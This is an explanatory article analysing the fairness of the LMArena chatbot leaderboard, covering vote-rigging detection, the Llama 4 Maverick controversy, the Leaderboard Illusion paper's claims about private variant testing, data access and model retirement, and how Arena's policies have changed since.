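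Chiang and colleagues tested the detector on 25 users they had hand-picked as anomalous and 25 who seemed normal. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, so it caught 52% of the anomalous users. The paper reports a 90% true positive rate, but that figure roughly matches the share of flagged users who were anomalous.

Even that result may overstate how well the detector would catch rigging. The anomalous users in the test had typed nonsense or sent "hi" a hundred times, whereas someone trying to promote a model could vote normally most of the time. Most of the anomalous users it missed had misbehaved only occasionally. False alarms could also be a problem. If 1 user in 100 were anomalous, a detector with the same error rates would flag seven or eight normal users for every anomalous one it flagged, though a test on 50 people is too small to measure those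 rates precisely.

Arena discards conversations in which users try to identify the models, and since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently to all votes, and reported that rankings hardly changed. The small change is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show how many manipulated votes the filters miss. Arena's changelog gives no detection rate for the anomaly filter.

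Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring verified accounts, looking for people whose votes consistently help one model, and stopping users from viewing many battles without voting. These measures would make it harder for one person to manipulate the rankings, but a coordinated group could still spread its votes across many accounts. Requiring accounts might also deter some of the casual visitors whose votes the Arena wants.

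Copies of models need a different remedy because they come from the people who submit models, not from voters. The simplest is to refuse many similar entries at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving less weight to wins by weaker models, which cut the largest possible rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increased the average possible rise, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Nauru uses a similarly weighted form of the Borda count in its elections, and tactical voting and nomination seem to work less well there than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary form.

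Rigging by choice of prompts is the hardest kind to deal with, because every vote can be sincere. In one simulation, adding prompts in Hungarian lifted the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th because it did well in that language. A large group of real Hungarian users could have the same effect unintentionally. Grouping prompts by language or topic and giving each group a fixed weight would limit this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

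## Do large companies get an unfair advantage?

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. The launch announcement, quoted by Willison in *Llama 4*, credited "an experimental chat version" with an Arena score of 1417. That score put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

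Meta said it had "optimized for conversationality" in the experimental version, which AINews described as an advantage when people compare chat answers. The released version came 32nd when the Arena tested it. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that it finished below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. The drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) cautioned that the gaps between models were often marginal.

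It is not clear that Meta broke a rule. The Arena did not specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena's team said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized. The team published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the ranking and promised to tighten the rules. The policy in force in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a provider that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

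### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which argued that the Arena's ordinary rules favored a few large companies. They later presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The lead authors worked at Cohere, whose Command and Aya models compete on the Arena. In a passage Willison quotes, they say they noticed one of their models appearing in few battles, asked the organizers about it in November 2024, and learned that some providers were privately testing several variants at once.

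Cohere therefore had an interest in the outcome, but it also had data that most academics could not get, including the prompts the Arena had sent to its models. The study drew on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. The Arena's released records left out private tests, so the researchers wrote a script that visited the site between January and March 2025 and took part in 5,864 battles. The script asked both models who they were, followed up with a trivial question, and voted for a tie. The Arena discards such battles, so this should not have affected the ranking.

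The script found 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the ranking for questions about images. No academic laboratory had any. Asking a model who made it is not fully reliable, since some of the Arena's own test systems answered that they were ChatGPT. However, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not dispute the count for Meta.

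LMArena disputed that this was preferential treatment. It said that any provider could submit as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more. It also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But according to the paper, Cohere had never entered a private variant on the Arena before this study, and it made its entries on the main ranking to measure the effect of private testing. Those tests are therefore poor evidence that providers in general knew they could test variants privately.

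LMArena also denied that its policy was unstated, and each side is partly right. LMSYS (2024) had publicly said that providers could test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results in private. It did not mention that a company could enter many variants and release only the best one. Private testing was common. According to LMArena's *Two Year Celebration*, the Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests by spring 2025, alongside more than 400 public models.

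### How much picking the best variant helps

Every score contains some luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote. A company that tests several variants and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to keep a lucky one, so the score it publishes will on average be too high. This is selection bias, and it occurs even if the variants are identical.

A single variant is as likely to score too low as too high. But if the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 identical variants will score about 15 points too high on average, the best of 27 about 20, and the best of 50 about 22. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants.

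The real amount of luck depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues estimate its standard deviation, for a model facing opponents of equal strength, as

luck in a score ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is 6.3 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. LMArena's own simulation of the same situation gave about 11, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone can raise a score.

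The published dispute was about much larger numbers. In the first version of the paper, a simulation showed that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena's side, argued that the researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve whose width they had chosen, and that this choice determined the result. The researchers redid the simulation with artificial battles and a Bradley-Terry fit, but the second version of the paper is inconsistent about the gain, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

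Gains of this size are possible only if the variants really differ. Suppose a company tests 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The variant with the highest measured score will be about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points reflect a real difference in voters' preferences, and the other 4 are luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, whereas the Arena's team counts only the part due to luck and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

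For a single model, the Arena's position seems right. If voters really prefer the chosen variant, and the company releases that variant, its score is accurate. The argument is weaker for comparisons between companies. In another of the paper's simulations, a company with generally weaker models overtook a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted one. The ranking would correctly show which submitted model voters preferred, but it would mislead anyone who used it to judge which company builds better models. The "best" variant is also just the one that wins the most votes, and Meta chose to release a different one.

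The researchers also tried this on the live site. They submitted two copies of the same model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the Arena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. With intervals of about ±21 points, identical models would score at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. But a company that submits twice can exploit that noise by keeping the higher score. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is harder to explain by chance, though even those intervals overlapped slightly.

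The advantage from luck shrinks as people keep voting after the release. At the time, LMArena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, including votes cast during testing. If a company picked the luckiest of 27 identical variants at that point, its score would start about 16 points too high. Another 2,000 votes would halve the error, and by 20,000 votes it would be under 2 points. LMArena is therefore right that the bias disappears in the long run, but companies publicize their scores at launch, when the error is largest.

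### Who gets the data

Every battle also gives a provider a real user's prompt. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the model receives, while a company whose model runs elsewhere had to ask the Arena for a sample of up to 20%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Private variants add to a company's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

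The sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which a model appears, also varied widely. The highest rate the researchers saw was 34% for Google and OpenAI models and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. These are one-day peaks from small samples. OpenAI's peak comes from 100 battles on 28 February 2025, one day after the date in GPT-4.5's full name, and the Arena deliberately shows new models more often. Google also had far more chances to record a high peak, with 25 models in the sample to Reka's one, but a tenfold difference is too large to explain that way.

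LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because users enjoy the site more that way. The reweighting in the score calculation is meant to keep this from biasing the ranking, but it does nothing about the extra data their makers get.

LMArena also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, reporting 8.8% when LMArena's figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covered only models with fully open-source licenses and left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The researchers later reported 61.4% of data for proprietary models and 29.7% for open-weight ones. Those figures and the original 8.8% add up to almost exactly 100%, so the researchers' total for all open models is about 38.5%, close to LMArena's. The two totals may measure slightly different things, because LMArena wrote in another post that over 40% of battles *include* an open model. Each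 battle has two models, so that percentage can be higher than open models' share of the data. Open models also don't come only from small companies, since Meta, the heaviest user of private testing in the study, released its models with open weights.

Extra prompts are useful for training if later users ask similar things. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that reached Cohere from the Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of prompts were repeats or near-repeats. Many of these repeats occurred within the same month. Overlap between months is more relevant to training, and it was smaller. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts came back word for word, or 9% including close paraphrases.

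To see how much the data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
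|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score did not improve. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning a model gets better at one test without getting better in general. But MMLU doesn't test how well a model writes open-ended answers, so this result can't show that the improvement was limited to the Arena.

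LMArena objected that no human had voted in this experiment, and that results from a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge are not reliable evidence about the Arena itself. ArenaHard's rankings do agree closely with the Arena's (the paper gives a correlation of 98.6%), but this may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The NeurIPS abstract describes the gain more carefully, as a gain on ArenaHard. Arena's later success with an image generator trained on its votes is better evidence that training on Arena data helps, because people judged the results. Data from text battles is very likely to be of some use for the same purpose.

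### Models that disappear

The Arena cannot keep every old model in battles. In spring 2025 its software listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, and called these "silently deprecated". The two groups probably overlap, since they add up to more than 243, so the number dropped without notice was likely somewhat below 205. About 88% of open models had been retired either way, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. This difference is fairly modest, and the lack of notice seems the more serious complaint.

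Retiring models can distort scores when the mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was unusually good at Russian but was retired in 2023, its score would barely reflect that strength, and the models it could have beaten would keep scores that were too high.

The researchers simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second, and the battles gradually shifted from the first kind to the second. When D retired halfway through, B kept its early wins and never faced D on the tasks where D was stronger. As a result, B finished too high and D too low, which changed the order of the models. Strengths rarely reverse this sharply in practice, so the simulation shows how the distortion works but does not measure its size on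 the Arena. The researchers also warned that retirements could split the models into groups with no opponents in common, but they did not show that this had happened.

LMArena did not contest the count of retired models in its reply, and promised to mark retirements clearly.

### What has changed since

LMArena promised three changes in its reply and has made all of them. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, states that every provider may test multiple variants, and promises a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. In September 2025 the company began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after the release. This goes further than the original promise, which covered only models chosen from more than 10 variants tested in parallel.

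The paper's five recommendations went further still. The October 2026 policy compares with them as follows:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no withdrawals | Not adopted. The provider gets the results privately and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Cap the number of private variants per provider | No fixed cap, only the limits of the system's capacity |
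| Set precise rules for retiring models, and retire open and proprietary ones in proportion | A public list of retirements, but only examples of reasons for them |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Sampling of public models is "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| Publish all tests, retirements and sampling rates | Retirements only |

Arena has thus become more open about private testing without restricting it. It guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model. It requires at least 1,000 votes for a score, though it typically collects more. At that minimum, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. This makes the "preliminary" mark important, but the policy doesn't specify how many new votes are needed to remove it.

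Arena now gives less detail about how it adjusts sampling. In April 2026, its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example, but the October version leaves this out. In mid-2025, Arena promised to release 100% of the votes behind the public ranking so that anyone could reproduce it, but it now promises "a fraction" of its data.

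### Selling to the companies it ranks

In 2024 the Arena's organizers could answer questions about conflicts of interest by pointing out that they were funded by gifts with "no strings attached". The company now makes its money from sales, partly to the laboratories it ranks. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* calls the problem structural because the same laboratories pay for private tests and compete in public, which invites suspicion even if the scoring is sound. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a podcast interview with two of the founders, discusses whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest.

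The company says its business depends on neutrality, because AI companies want evaluations they can rely on and would soon have no use for a ranking that customers could buy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not allege that anyone had paid for a better rank, and it appeared months before the paid service existed.

The incentive works best against favoritism that outsiders can detect. If they had all the votes, they could probably spot a score that didn't follow from them. They would have much more trouble noticing that a good customer's models appeared in more battles, or that the customer got to test more private variants when capacity was short. In 2025, a rival company needed three months of automated visits to find such differences. Customers and voters also have few alternatives. According to Constantin, Arena's only direct competitor, Yupp, closed in March 2026. Publishing sampling rates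 and the number of private tests per provider would let outsiders check whether paying customers get better treatment.
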